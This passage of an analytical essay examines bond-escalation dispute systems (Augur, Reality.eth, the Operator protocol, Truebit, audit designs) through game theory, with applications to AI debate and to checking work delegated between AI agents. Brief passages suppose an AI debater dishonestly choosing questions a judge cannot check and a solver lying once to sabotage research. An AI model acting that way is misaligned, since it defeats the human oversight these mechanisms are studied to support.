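If more than half of all REP backs the truth, an attack can't succeed at any price. The 2018 version assumed that 20% would, so it required REP's total market value to be 7.5 times the money in open bets. Version 2.0 assumes nearly 50%, because tokens that their owners fail to move within 60 days become locked and probably worthless. It therefore requires only 3 times, though the designers aim for 5 in case bets surge before a popular event. Augur raises its fees when REP falls short of the target, but it can do so only once a week.

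### Outside bets

Anyone can set up a bet elsewhere that pays out according to Augur's result, without paying Augur's reporters. Such bets increase what a liar can gain. If they draw traders away from Augur, they also reduce the fees that support the price of REP. Augur can add up the money in its own markets but can't measure how much people have bet elsewhere, so its designers concede that nobody can be certain the condition holds. Williams and Peterson conjecture that no public oracle can solve this problem.

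Augur's proposed successor tries to make an attack more expensive instead. According to The Defiant's *Augur Reveals Lituus Oracle Infra to Fight Market Manipulation Across DeFi*, it would auction new REP after a fork, so an attacker would have to buy a dominant share twice. The attacker's possible gain would still be unknown.

An attack costs less if tokens on the false side keep some value, as they might in a dispute about wording. Augur's designers recall a market on the site TradeSports about whether North Korea would fire a missile beyond its airspace by the end of July 2006. North Korea did, but the contract required confirmation from the US Department of Defense, which had not given it, so TradeSports ruled that the conditions were not met. In Augur, token holders could split over such a case, and both versions of the token might keep some value.

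### More than one equilibrium

Even when the soundness condition holds, honest voting is only one of several equilibria. Once the holders have voted, the asker's payoff on that question doesn't depend on which tokens she drops. If the holders expect her to drop the tokens of those who voted truthfully, they do better to lie. With one question and no randomising, the paper's payoffs allow four equilibria, and the oracle returns a false answer in three.

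Williams and Peterson reply that someone who plans to keep using the oracle needs an honest pool and wouldn't pay for one she meant to ruin. That is a good reason to expect honest play, but it doesn't rule out the other equilibria. Williams and Peterson leave open whether a better mechanism could. "Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate" requires good answers in every equilibrium, and the simple oracle doesn't meet that requirement. Theorem 5 has a single equilibrium only because its premise excludes the other three.

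### When players can make binding agreements

So far each holder has acted alone. On a blockchain, people can make binding deals, for instance through a program that pays holders who stay silent. The vote withstands such deals as long as the soundness condition holds, because *I* already includes what all the holders could gain together.

The dispute rounds are easier to corrupt because the attacker only needs to keep holders from disputing the lie. To do this, the attacker must pay every holder who could dispute it at least what a dispute would earn. With a first stake of 1 and a return of 40%, the first dispute bond is 2 and earns 0.8. If the lie is worth 1,000 to the attacker, bribing everyone is unprofitable only if more than 1,250 separate holders could post that bond.

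Williams and Peterson treat the first round as the hardest one to protect, because the bribe per holder doubles each round. But fewer holders can afford the bond as it grows. Suppose 2,000 holders own 2 tokens each and one owns 1,000. Bribing all of them to stay silent in the first round costs about 1,600 tokens. The attacker can instead let a small holder object with a bond of 2 and then post a bond of 4. Only the large holder can afford the next bond of 8, and bribing that holder costs 3.2. Augur reduces this danger by letting small holders fill a bond together. *Can LLMs Help Decentralized Dispute Arbitration?* (2026) warns that a few large holders could also influence the results of UMA's vote if voting power becomes too concentrated.

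### What the theorem proves

Theorem 5 proves that parties who expect an honest vote will behave honestly before it, so the vote rarely has to take place. The doubling and the 50% return do not themselves favour true answers. If everyone expected the vote to go to the false answer, the same proof would show that a false answer goes undisputed and a true one is disputed.

The model also assumes that parties don't mind risk, never run out of money and can always post a bond in time. Posting in time depends on the blockchain, and Reality.eth's documentation warns that a wrong answer can stand if congestion prevents challengers from posting.

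Williams and Peterson also define truth narrowly. An answer counts as true only if it is common knowledge when someone asks the question, meaning that everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on. Roughly, anyone with internet access could confirm it quickly. If no answer meets that standard, the correct report is "Invalid". The winner of an election usually qualifies, but a long AI-written proof that only a few specialists can follow does not, even if it is correct.

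The facts can change during a dispute. In an example from Augur's designers, a market creator names her own website as the official source and changes what it shows after every round. Each dispute is correct when someone posts it, but some honest reporters lose money however the market ends.

*Forking in effort-intensive Schelling game systems*, a proposal written with Kleros in mind, assumes that reviewing a case takes real effort and that honest reviewers fairly often disagree with the answer an honest majority would choose. A challenger may then be right and still lose the bond, so posting the next bond is a bet on how the reviewers will vote.

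## When raising the stake is rational

A game with rising stakes but no judge helps show when it is worth posting another bond. *The Dollar Auction game* (Shubik, 1971) describes an auction for a dollar bill in which the highest bidder gets the dollar, but the second-highest bidder also pays.

### The dollar auction

Suppose one bidder has offered 95 cents and another has offered a dollar. The first bidder loses 95 cents by stopping, but only 5 cents by bidding $1.05 and winning, as Conversable Economist's *Martin Shubik's Dollar Auction Game* (2011) explains. The second bidder then faces the same choice, so the price can climb far past a dollar. Shubik wrote that total payments of three to five dollars were not uncommon, though he recommended playing at parties when spirits were high. *Competitive Escalation and Interventions* reports that in experiments, most people, including experienced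 managers, end up bidding more than €10 for €10.

Lescanne (2014), in *Intelligent Escalation and Relativity*, quotes the game theorist Martin Osborne's objection that nobody has to bid, so players who foresee a loss would stay out, and an outcome in which they lose can't be a subgame-perfect equilibrium.

*International Escalation and the Dollar Auction* (O'Neill, 1986) works out what rational bidders would do if each knew the other's budget. If both have $2.50 and bid in nickels, the first should open at 60 cents and the other should not bid. O'Neill reasons backwards from the budget. A bid of $2.50 always wins because nobody can top it, and a bidder will raise their own bid by up to 95 cents to win the dollar. Someone who has already bid $1.55 can therefore afford to jump to $2.50, while a rival who has bid less can't do so profitably, so a bid of $1.55 also wins. In the same way, someone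 who has bid 60 cents can afford to jump to $1.55. A rival who has bid nothing would have to pay more than the dollar is worth to reach $1.55 first, so the first bidder wins with the opening bid and makes a profit of 40 cents.

Waniek, Tran-Thanh and colleagues, in *The Dollar Auction with Spiteful Players*, extend this result. For ordinary players, their general formula reduces to an opening bid of

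(*b* − 1) mod (*s* − 1) + 1

where *b* is the budget and *s* the prize, both in nickels, and "mod" means the remainder after division. The answer is very sensitive to the budget. With $2.85 each, the first bidder has to open at 95 cents, but with $2.90 a single nickel is enough. Real bidders rarely know each other's budgets that precisely.

Later work found that escalation can be rational. Leininger (1989), in *Escalation and Cooperation in Conflict Situations*, confirmed that players in O'Neill's setting should not bid against each other. But in a more general model, he found equilibria in which they escalate and then settle into a draw, with both committed to the same amount. Demange (1992), in *Rational Escalation*, showed that when players are unsure of each other's strength, the only stable equilibrium may include escalation, with players bidding to find out who is stronger.

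Two bidders without budgets can also decide at random whether to continue. *Trilateral escalation in the dollar auction* (Ødegaard and Zheng, 2022) describes a two-bidder equilibrium in which the bidder who is behind raises with a probability of 90% if the prize is a dollar and bids rise by a nickel. A raise costs 10 cents, because it takes the bidder from a nickel below the leader to a nickel above, and it has a 10% chance of winning the dollar at once. The bidder therefore breaks even on average, however high the price already is. A single auction can run well past a dollar, but *Multilateral Deescalation in the Dollar Auction* (Ødegaard and Zheng, 2017) proves that no equilibrium brings the auctioneer more than the value of the prize on average. Equilibrium play therefore can't explain regular payments of three to five dollars, which must have another cause.

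Spite would be enough to make raising the stake rational. In Waniek and colleagues' model, if both bidders have $2.50 and care at least as much about the other's loss as about their own gain, one ends up paying $2.50 and the other $1.50.

### Who wins a war of attrition

The dollar auction is closely related to the war of attrition, a contest in which both sides keep losing more until one gives up. *Informational Effects in Conflict Escalation* (Sorokin and Winter, 2026) studies a version in which both sides instead face a rising risk of a disaster that leaves them with nothing. Each side knows roughly how much it values winning, but not how much the other side does.

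A party that concedes in time gets 1, and the winner gets 1 plus its private benefit. Suppose that benefit is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. By Sorokin and Winter's formula, a party with a benefit of 0.5 concedes once the accumulated risk of disaster reaches about 18%, while one with a benefit of 0.9 holds out until about 75%.

When both sides have more to gain, both hold out longer and disaster becomes more likely. Disaster becomes less likely if each side learns more precisely what it has to gain, while the average gain stays the same. Parties with little to gain then concede earlier, which more than offsets the others holding out longer.

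If neither side concedes too late, the side with more to gain wins. This is a poor way to verify an answer, because a liar may have far more to gain than the person who spotted the lie. Without its judge, a bond system would have the same problem.

### The threshold for raising

The winner of a bond dispute gets their earlier bonds back, unlike a bidder in a dollar auction, who never recovers earlier bids. If neither side concedes, the judge picks the winner.

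Suppose a party has staked *a* and its opponent has staked *b*. To stay in, the party must add *r*, after which the judge rules. It thinks it will win with probability *p*. Conceding costs it *a*. Raising earns it *b* if it wins and costs it *a* + *r* if it loses. It should therefore raise if

*pb* − (1 − *p*)(*a* + *r*) > −*a*

which simplifies to

*p* > *r*/(*a* + *b* + *r*)

In other words, its chance of winning must be greater than the new bond's share of all the money at stake. If the party also has an outside gain of *v* from its answer being accepted, *v* joins the denominator:

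*p* > *r*/(*a* + *b* + *r* + *v*)

With bonds of 1, 2, 4 and so on, the thresholds are:

| Next bond, *r* | Already staked by this party, *a* | Staked by the opponent, *b* | Threshold with no outside gain | With *v* = 7 | With *v* = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | 1 | 67% | 20% | 2% |
| 4 | 1 | 2 | 57% | 29% | 4% |
| 8 | 2 | 5 | 53% | 36% | 7% |
| 16 | 5 | 10 | 52% | 42% | 12% |
| 32 | 10 | 21 | 51% | 46% | 20% |
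| 64 | 21 | 42 | 50.4% | 48% | 28% |

With no outside gain, the threshold starts at 2/3, drops to 4/7 and then approaches 1/2. It never falls below 1/2, so if two parties agree about their chances, at most one of them has a reason to raise.

The threshold is highest at the first dispute. A challenger who thinks an answer is wrong, and is 60% sure the judge would agree, does better not to dispute it. If the same challenger had already posted 2 and faced a bond of 4, posting 8 would be rational. This looks a little like the trap in the dollar auction. Whoever posts the last bond before the verdict can earn only the usual 50% return, so a challenger who expects to post it should be at least 67% sure before starting.

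With an outside gain, the threshold instead starts very low and rises with the stakes, because the bonds gradually outweigh the gain. A liar with a 10% chance of fooling the judge and 100 units to gain would post a bond of 8 units but not one of 16. If the chance of fooling the judge is *q*, the liar gives up once the next bond exceeds about *q*/(1 − 2*q*) times the outside gain. That is an eighth of the gain for a 10% chance and twice the gain for a 40% chance. At a 50% chance, no bond is large enough to make the liar give up.

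A party to a bond dispute should count its earlier stake when deciding whether to raise, because that stake is not yet lost. This differs from the sunk-cost effect, in which people often continue because of money they have already lost. A party that wrote off its first 2 units would demand a 62% chance of winning before posting 8, when 53% is enough, and so would concede too often.

Language models on their own seem fairly resistant to the sunk-cost effect. *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal* (2026) found an effect of at most 1.9 percentage points in gpt-oss-120B, an open model from OpenAI, compared with about 35 points in people. In *Getting out of the Big-Muddy*, Barkett, Long and Kröger (2025) had OpenAI's o4-mini split $20 million between two divisions of a company. When the model had chosen the failing division itself, it gave that division $4.65 million on average, slightly less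 than when someone else had made the choice.

The same model behaved very differently when paired with a copy of itself. When two copies deliberated as equals, they kept backing the failing choice in 99.2% of trials, compared with 46.2% when one copy decided and the other only advised. The copies were cooperating rather than competing, and neither had a stake of its own, so the result may not carry over to debates. It does suggest that testing a single model is a poor way to predict how two will behave together.

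### Fees and destroyed stakes

The formula assumes that raising costs nothing beyond the bond, that the winner receives all of the loser's stake, and that the party can afford the bond and doesn't mind risk. It also assumes that the opponent won't concede.

If a party must also pay a fee *f* that it never gets back, the threshold becomes

(*r* + *f*)/(*a* + *b* + *r*)

With a fee of 3, the threshold is above 100% at the first dispute, so even a challenger who is certain of winning should stay out. At a bond of 64, the fee raises the threshold only from 50.4% to 53%. Fixed fees therefore mostly discourage small disputes.

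Destroying part of the loser's stake raises the chance of winning that a challenger needs at every level. If the system destroys 20%, as Augur's second version does, a challenger needs a 71% chance at the first dispute, and the threshold settles near 54% instead of 50% in later disputes. In return, an attacker who plays both sides loses money.

A fixed fee has a different effect when a party can pay it to call the judge instead of posting another bond, because the threshold is then only *f*/(*a* + *b*). In the example with Alice and Bob at the start, it was 3/15, or 20%. Once the bond reaches 64, 127 units are at stake, and a party with a 2.4% chance of winning should pay 3 units for a hearing. Large stakes deter a liar from entering such a dispute, but a liar already in one should call the judge even with a small chance of winning. A fee that grows with the stakes, as in Kleros, avoids this.

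### Bluffing

A party may raise in the hope that its opponent will give up. Suppose the opponent concedes with probability *c* and otherwise the judge rules. The party's overall chance of winning is then

*c* + (1 − *c*)*p*

and this is the number that has to exceed the threshold. A liar with a 10% chance before the judge and no outside gain should post 4 only if the opponent will concede more than 52% of the time. With an outside gain of 7, about 21% is enough. With an outside gain of 100, the liar doesn't need any concessions at all.

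An honest party can make bluffing unprofitable by not conceding too often, as long as the bluffer has little to gain outside the dispute. Raising the stake sharply doesn't help the bluffer much. Someone who posts 1,000 against a bond of 1, knowing the judge would reject the claim, needs the opponent to concede 99.9% of the time to break even. But if the claim is worth another 1,000 outside the dispute, the bluff is profitable if it works half the time.

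### Limited budgets

Bluffing always works against someone who can't afford the next bond. *Jump Bidding and Budget Constraints in All-Pay Auctions and Wars of Attrition* (Dekel, Jackson and Wolinsky, 2006) analyses auctions in which both sides pay their bids and know each other's budgets. If bids can rise only by the smallest step, the bidder with the larger budget wins almost for free, even if the other values the prize much more and both budgets far exceed its value. The poorer bidder would drop out near the limit of their budget, because the richer one can always go one step further. Both foresee this, so the poorer bidder drops out one step earlier, and the same reasoning applies at each earlier step, back to the first bid.

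Allowing larger raises changes who wins. With unlimited budgets, the bidder who values the prize more wins, because that bidder could raise by an amount the other wouldn't want to match. In equilibrium, the threat of such a raise is enough, so nobody makes it. With limited budgets, the winner usually depends on the smaller of each bidder's budget and valuation.

Bonds without a judge would favour the rich for much the same reason. An honest party that can pay for a hearing avoids this problem, because it can go to the judge instead of matching the next bond. A poor party therefore needs a cheap hearing, but a cheap hearing also encourages liars to take their chances with the judge. Reality.eth avoids this conflict by letting other people post the honest side's bonds.

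### Caution and overconfidence

Caution raises the required chance of winning most when a bond is large relative to a party's wealth. Suppose someone with logarithmic utility for money started with 100 units and already has 21 at stake. Posting a further bond of 64 is rational only if they have at least a 74% chance of winning, compared with 50.4% for someone indifferent to risk. If they had started with 1,000 units, 52% would be enough. Rising bonds can therefore drive out an honest individual who would probably win, while a wealthier company with a weaker case continues.

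Overconfidence, by contrast, keeps disputes going. If both sides put their chances at 70%, both exceed every threshold in the table for a party with no outside gain. The thresholds fall as the bonds grow, so neither side has reason to stop before the judge rules unless it changes its mind or runs out of money. Escalation then filters out very few disputes, so it matters whether language models' stated confidence matches how often they win.

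### The doubling cube

Backgammon is a well-studied case of two players raising stakes on an uncertain outcome. Before rolling the dice, a player can offer to double the stake. The opponent either gives up and pays the current stake, or plays on for twice as much and gains the sole right to offer the next double. As with bonds, the winner loses nothing and the right to raise alternates.

Keeler and Spencer (1975), in *Optimal Doubling in Backgammon*, analysed a simplified game in which each player's chance of winning changes without jumps. They found that a player should double on reaching an 80% chance of winning, and that the opponent should accept if their own chance of winning is at least 20%.

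Suppose the stake is 1, a player offers to double it, and the opponent has exactly a 20% chance of winning. If the opponent refuses, they lose 1. If they accept, the stake becomes 2. In a fair game where the chance of winning changes smoothly, a player at 20% has a 20/80, or 1/4, chance of reaching 80% before falling to 0. At 80%, the opponent can double back and collect 2. Otherwise they lose 2. Accepting therefore gives an average of 2 × 1/4 − 2 × 3/4 = −1, the same as refusing. Without the right to double back, the opponent would need a 25% chance of winning for accepting to match refusing.

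In *Optimal Doubling Thresholds in Backgammon-like Stochastic Games*, Ju, Leifer and colleagues (2024) calculated the thresholds for other rules. If only one double remains, a player should offer it at a 75% chance of winning, and if two remain, the first should come at about 81%. If each offer multiplies the stake by ten instead of two, with no limit on the number of offers, a player should make one at about 69%. The opponent should then give up with any chance below 31%, so a larger raise makes players give up in better positions than a double would.

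In the model, both players know the exact odds, so they learn nothing new from an offer. In a real game, they have to estimate the odds. A player who follows the 80% rule and doubles reveals that they estimate their chance of winning to be at least 80%. An opponent who accepts reveals that they estimate their own chance to be at least 20%. Unlike the odds in Christiano's scheme, a double gives only a bound on a player's estimate, but it requires only a single yes or no decision.

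An observer has to know how close the game is to its end to interpret the bound correctly. A player should double with any chance of winning above 50% just before a throw that will decide the game, because there will be no later opportunity. In Keeler and Spencer's simulated endgame, the best threshold for a first double ranged from a 65% to a 73% chance of winning. A bond is ambiguous in the same way, because one posted just before the verdict may show only a slight preference, while one posted early may also show a willingness to go much further.

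Players who double readily can also push the stakes very high. If both players double at a 65% chance of winning and accept every double, the average stake in the smooth game is infinite. Keeler and Spencer note that many backgammon experts recommended roughly this strategy. Real games end at finite stakes because money is limited and the odds change less smoothly. In Augur, the fork threshold limits the stakes.

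### Which disputes reach the judge

The formula assumes that the parties can estimate *p*. They might look at how often the judge has been right before, but the judge's past cases are not a random sample.

*The Judging Game* (Katz and Sandroni, 2022) models this selection effect for courts, following earlier work by Priest and Klein. Suppose a plaintiff and a defendant are fighting over 1 unit, and a trial costs each of them *c*. The plaintiff accepts any settlement above his expected award minus *c*. The defendant offers anything up to her expected loss plus *c*. They go to trial only if the plaintiff's estimate of his chance of winning exceeds the defendant's estimate of it by more than 2*c*. The same gap pays for Judy's time in Christiano's scheme.

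When one side clearly has the better arguments, both can predict the verdict, so they settle. When the arguments are evenly balanced, they may disagree about the judge. For instance, one side may think the judge favors it while the other expects even odds. These are the cases that go to trial, and an unbiased judge's ruling on them is little more accurate than a coin toss.

Suppose a judge rules correctly on all of 900 clear questions and on half of 100 hard ones, for an overall accuracy of 95%. If the parties settle the clear questions and bring only the hard ones to a hearing, the judge is right in only half of the hearings. An honest party that relied on the 95% would post every bond in the table, but its real chance of winning is 50%, which is below the 50.4% it needs at a bond of 64 and further below the 54% it needs if the system destroys part of the stakes. The judge may thus be least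 accurate in long disputes, where raising the stake is rational for the honest side only if the judge is at least slightly better than a coin toss.

Debates between AI systems could make this worse. Katz and Sandroni assume that the judge knows as much about the law as the parties do, so a case is equally hard for all of them. But an AI debater may know which answer to a question is true and also know that the judge can't tell. A dishonest debater would pick such questions if it had a choice.

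The selection also affects how much work judges want to do. If they always study the arguments, mostly hard cases reach trial, and the effort seems wasted because it hardly changes their rulings. If they stop studying the arguments, parties with clearly bad cases have less reason to settle, and judges make avoidable errors. Katz and Sandroni call this the paradox of open methods. In equilibrium, judges evaluate some cases and not others, and some clear cases do go to trial. With certain costs, clear cases are slightly more likely to go to trial than hard ones, so the selection can be weak.

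A judge's record in contested cases is therefore a poor guide to how well the threat of a hearing deters clear lies. Operators could measure this deterrent effect separately by having the judge rule on a random sample of disputes that ended in a concession.

### Reading a concession

A concession puts an upper limit on the party's estimate of its chance of winning, but the limit can be high. With no outside gain, a party that refuses to post 4 shows only that it puts its chance below 57%, so it may still think it would probably win. The cautious person with 100 units might refuse to post 64 even with a 70% chance of winning. Someone who stops because they have no money left reveals nothing about their estimate.

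The debater's estimate is also of how the judge will rule, rather than of whether the answer is true. So an expert who is certain of an answer but expects the judge to misunderstand it has the same reason to concede as a liar who expects to be caught.

Meyer-ter-Vehn, Smith and Bognar (2017), in *A Conversational War of Attrition*, study a similar ambiguity with two jurors who have to agree on a verdict. Each knows part of the truth and dislikes delay. One worries more about acquitting the guilty, the other about convicting the innocent. If these biases are small or the jurors strongly dislike delay, a juror who concedes has learned from the other's persistence and now agrees with the verdict. If the biases are strong or the jurors are very patient, a juror may concede only to end the argument, while still thinking the verdict is wrong.

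Holding out can mislead an observer too. Late in the debate, a patient juror without much bias may keep voting against the verdict he would choose on his own, because agreeing would end the discussion and another round might tell him more about what the other juror knows.

A concession is stronger evidence that a party expected to lose when the party gave up more by conceding. If winning would bring a party 100 units from outside the dispute and it won't post even 2, it must put its chance of winning below 2%, assuming it has the money. The same reasoning applies to a party that refuses to pay 3 units for a hearing when 127 are at stake. Refusing to double an already large bond is much weaker evidence.

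## Who pays to check an answer

A bond dispute starts when someone doubts an answer enough to post a bond against it. Before that, a challenger has to read the answer and look for mistakes. Someone who spends a day checking a long proof and finds it correct earns nothing for the work, because a bond system pays only for finding errors.

### The Operator protocol

*Operator* (Shi and Joo, 2025) proposes a bond system for work that AI agents delegate to one another. A customer publishes a task with its goal, data and rules for doing and checking it. An agent called the solver posts a bond, does the task and publishes the result with supporting evidence. For a fixed period, any other agent can become a challenger by posting a bond and explaining what is wrong with the result. If nobody does, the result is final and the solver gets the bond back.

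If someone disputes an answer, the network picks a verifier or a group of verifiers, who also have bonds at risk, to rule for one side. A new challenger can dispute that ruling during its own challenge period, and a new verifier then judges it. This repeats until a ruling goes unchallenged. Shi and Joo suggest using the protocol to evaluate AI models, review open-source code and audit financial programs on blockchains. In an audit, the auditor posts the bond, and anyone who finds a violation that the auditor missed can claim the bond.

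The protocol depends on one condition:

*B* > *F*/*P*

Here *B* is the bond, *F* is the cost of a challenge and *P* is the estimated chance that the result contains an error. A challenger expects to earn *PB* − *F*, which is positive exactly when the condition holds. If a challenge costs 1 and one answer in 50 is wrong, the bond must exceed 50. Shi and Joo conclude that telling the truth is "strictly dominant" for the solver, meaning it pays better than lying whatever everyone else does.

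That can't be right, because a lie that nobody checks costs the solver nothing. Shi and Joo argue that a false result costs the solver *PB* on average, and that this is more than *F*. But *F* is the challenger's cost, and the solver compares *PB* with the gain from lying, which the condition leaves out. Suppose the bond is 100, checking costs 1 and *P* is 2%. *PB* is then 2, so the condition holds. If an unchecked lie earns the solver 20 and the chance of getting caught is also 2%, lying still earns 17.6 on average.

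The example uses 2% for two different things, as Shi and Joo do. They define *P* as the chance that an error exists, but use it as the chance that someone challenges a false result when they calculate the solver's losses, and as the chance of detecting an error in their conclusion. The chance that an error exists tends to fall as the chances of challenge and detection rise. If challengers caught every error, solvers would stop lying, and wrong answers would become less likely. If the chance of an error fell to zero, no bond would be large enough to make checking worthwhile.

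Checking wastes money if every solver is honest, but once checkers stop, solvers can profit by cheating. Researchers call this the verifier's dilemma. Zhao, Chen and Zhou (2024) prove a version of it in *It Takes Two*. If checking costs anything and a correct answer always passes an honest check, no scheme of rewards and penalties has an equilibrium in which the solver is always honest and the checker always checks. This result also rules out Shi and Joo's weaker claim that correctness is an equilibrium.

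The same problem comes up at each level of appeal, because a ruling that nobody disputes becomes final even if nobody has read it. Shi and Joo require the total expected profit from challenges across all levels to be positive. But that total can be positive even if challenging a wrong ruling at the second level loses money, in which case the wrong ruling would stand.

### The inspection game

Instead, the solver cheats some of the time and the checker checks some of the time. In *Incentive Schemes for Rollup Validators*, Mamageishvili and Felten (2023) calculate how often each happens. They work at Offchain Labs, which develops rollups. A rollup processes transactions away from the main blockchain. In the kind they study, the main chain accepts the results unless someone shows they are wrong.

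Suppose a check costs 1, the bond is 100 and an unchecked false answer earns the solver 20. A checker who finds an error wins the bond. Two conditions fix the equilibrium rates:

- The checker breaks even if 100 times the error rate equals 1, so 1% of answers are false.
- The solver breaks even if 20 times the chance of no check equals 100 times the chance of a check, so the checker looks at 20/120, or 16.7%, of answers.

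In general, if a check costs *C*, the bond is *B* and an unchecked lie gains *U*, the error rate is *C*/*B* and the checking rate is *U*/(*B* + *U*). *opML* (2024), a proposal for running machine-learning models under a similar dispute system, also has only a mixed equilibrium.

Operator's condition requires the bond to be greater than *C*/*P*. In this equilibrium the two are exactly equal. If the bond were greater, checking would be profitable, more agents would check, and solvers would lie less until the profit disappeared. Raising the bond therefore doesn't secure the condition for long. It lowers both the error rate and the checking rate:

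| Bond | Answers that are false | Answers checked | False answers that nobody catches | Accepted answers that are false, per 100,000 given |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 4% | 44% | 56% | 2,222 |
| 100 | 1% | 16.7% | 83% | 833 |
| 1,000 | 0.1% | 2.0% | 98% | 98 |
| 10,000 | 0.01% | 0.2% | 99.8% | 10 |

Users are better off with the larger bond, because fewer false answers get through. But any given lie is also more likely to succeed.

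Bonds do better here than ordinary fines. *Finite Population Dynamics Resolve the Central Paradox of the Inspection Game* (Ishikawa and Fontanari, 2025) re-examines the classic inspection game between citizens and police, in which a heavier penalty reduces inspections but leaves the equilibrium crime rate unchanged. The crime rate depends on what an inspection costs and what an inspector earns for a catch, and the fine affects neither. A forfeited bond is both the penalty and the checker's reward, so a larger bond also raises the reward for a catch. If the system destroys a fifth of the bond, the reward in the example falls to 80 and the error rate rises to 1.25%.

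Extra checkers don't help, because each one relies on the others and expects a smaller share of the reward. Under Mamageishvili and Felten's formulas, ten checkers who split the reward would each check about 1.8% of answers. The chance that at least one of them checks a given answer would still be 16.7%, and the error rate would rise slightly, to 1.08%. This weakens Shi and Joo's rule of thumb that more bonded verifiers make a system safer, at least when the verifiers also have to find the errors.

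### How much harm the dilemma does

The dilemma may do less harm than it seems to. In the example, 0.83% of answers are lies that get accepted, and each gains the solver 20. If users lose what the solver gains, the average loss is 0.17 per answer. The formulas imply that this loss is always less than the cost of one check. In Mamageishvili and Felten's own example, a check costs $1, the solver deposits $1 million, the checker deposits $100,000, and a successful lie could steal $1 billion. Only about one claim in 1.1 million is false, and the average loss is about 91 cents per claim.

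This is reassuring only if the checkers know how much a lie is worth to the solver. If they think it is worth 20, they check a sixth of the answers. A solver who secretly gains 900 would then earn 733 on average from each lie. Someone sabotaging research might lie only once, so the checkers could not learn from earlier lies. A false answer can also harm users far more than it benefits the solver.

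The two rates may never settle. Ishikawa and Fontanari model citizens and inspectors who copy whoever earns more, without calculating an equilibrium. When crime is rare, inspectors lose money and give up, crime spreads, and inspectors return. The rates cycle in very large populations, but chance eventually ends the cycle in small ones. With very few inspectors, crime takes over completely if it starts out rare, because the inspectors give up first. Irving and colleagues similarly worry that honest debaters would lose the ability to point out lies during training.

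Penalties also work only if the operator has enough stake to lose. *Repeated-Game Security for Restaking-Based Verifiable Inference* (2026) shows that a system which takes only a fixed share of an operator's stake can deter a single false answer but still fail over many rounds, because each penalty shrinks the stake and makes the next penalty smaller.

### Planting errors

Teutsch and Reitwießner (2017), in *A scalable verification solution for blockchains*, designed Truebit, a market for outsourced computation, around the verifier's dilemma. They considered paying people to check answers, but people could take the money without checking. They also considered paying only when someone finds an error, but nobody would check if errors were too rare. They decided to pay people for finding errors and to make sure that there are some to find.

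Truebit forces the solver to submit a wrong answer in about one of every 1,000 tasks. The solver first commits to two answers, one right and one wrong. A random number, made from the solver's secret and data that the blockchain produces afterwards, determines which one to submit. Checkers can't tell whether an error was forced until they have decided whether to challenge. Whoever finds a forced error wins a jackpot, and the customer receives the right answer.

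If a check costs 1 and one answer in 1,000 has a planted error, the jackpot has to be at least 1,000. Customers fund it through a tax, which Teutsch and Reitwießner estimate at 500% to 5,000% of the cost of the task. In principle, paying for one check of every answer would add only about 100% to that cost. Teutsch and Reitwießner want several checkers for each task, and people may demand extra pay for such irregular income.

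The jackpot also attracts fraud, since a checker could pose as several people to collect several shares. Truebit therefore reduces the total when more people claim it. If *k* people find the error, each gets *J*/2^(*k*−1), where *J* is the full jackpot, so one person with three identities would collect three quarters of what one identity would earn. But an attacker can exploit this rule by challenging a planted error a hundred times, which reduces the jackpot to almost nothing. Once the other checkers leave in frustration, the attacker can submit a false answer.

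As a defence, Teutsch and Reitwießner have checkers pick tasks at random and ignore such episodes. If an average of five honest checkers per task do this, the chance that no honest checker picks a given task is below 1%.

In the inspection game, planting errors in slightly more than 1% of answers would make it worthwhile to check every answer. A solver who lied would then always lose the bond. Honest mistakes also make checking worthwhile. If a solver gets 3% of its answers wrong despite its best efforts, checkers earn 3 for every 1 they spend, so they will check every answer. The solver then loses an average of 3 per answer in forfeited bonds, which customers have to cover in the price.

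For a computation, any wrong output can serve as a planted error, because checkers see only a coded fingerprint of the answer and have to redo the work to compare their result with it. A research report needs planted mistakes that look like real ones, or checkers could learn to find the planted kind and ignore the rest. Zhao and colleagues add that simple planting works for lazy checkers, but that malicious ones may make false reports, which somebody then has to check.

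Mamageishvili and Felten have another way to test checkers' attention without planting anything. The correct output and a checker's secret key together determine whether the checker must respond to a claim. A checker who hasn't computed the output can't tell whether to respond, and loses a deposit for getting it wrong. On average, the payments still have to cover the cost of checking every answer. The method also needs an output that everyone can reproduce exactly, so it doesn't suit an essay or a research project.

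### Random audits

If someone can commit to checking a fixed share of answers, most of this cost disappears. *EigenAI* (2026), a design for verifying that an AI model ran as claimed, gives the condition for deterring a cheat:

(1 − *a*)*G* < *aS*

where *a* is the chance of getting caught, *G* is the gain from cheating and *S* is the penalty. With a gain of 20 and a penalty of 100, *a* has to be above 16.7%. That is the checking rate from the inspection game, but the result is different. An auditor who has promised to check slightly more than 16.7% of answers keeps doing so when errors stop, so the solver has no reason to lie at all. *Recursive Inspection Games* (2014) proves a similar result for an inspector with a limited number of visits. If the inspector can commit to a random schedule, the other side obeys the rules as long as inspections remain.

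Larger bonds now work as intended. With a bond of 1,000, auditing 2% of answers is enough. But if solvers are honest, they forfeit no bonds, so the auditors' pay has to come from someone else.

*TAO* (2025), a dispute system for neural-network outputs, charges users a fee for random audits and also allows voluntary challenges. It adds the audit and challenge rates to get the chance of detection. If the total is 5%, the penalty has to be at least 20 times what the solver would save by cheating, for example by running a smaller model. *TAO* treats the challenge rate as fixed, but the inspection game suggests it would fall as the penalty rises, so a cautious operator would count only the audits when setting the penalty.

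The auditors also need a reason to do the work. Under *TAO*'s rules, their fee has to exceed the cost of an audit, but an auditor who approved an answer without checking it would collect the same fee and avoid that cost. Planted errors could test the auditors, and this would cost less than testing a checker who reviews every answer, because there are fewer audits than answers.

*TAO* and *EigenAI* also check only that a model performed the computation it was supposed to, so a false answer passes if the model ran correctly.

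### Subsidised challengers

Shi and Joo acknowledge that agents may not bother to check obscure tasks, because they think errors are too unlikely. They suggest funding challengers to investigate "regardless of expected profit", but don't say who would pay or how to tell whether the challengers had looked.

If the operator can confirm that a check took place, a subsidy reduces its cost. Paying half the cost would halve the error rate in the example to 0.5%. Without that confirmation, it is the first idea that Teutsch and Reitwießner rejected. With a check that costs 1, a bond of 100 and a gain of 20, the remedies compare as follows:

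| Remedy | False answers given | Answers checked | Outside money per answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1% | 16.7% | 0 |
| Subsidy of half the cost of each confirmed check | 0.5% | 16.7% | 0.08 |
| Audits of slightly more than 16.7% of answers | 0 | 16.7% | 0.17 |
| Errors planted in slightly more than 1% of answers, with a reward of 100 | 0 | 100% | 1 |

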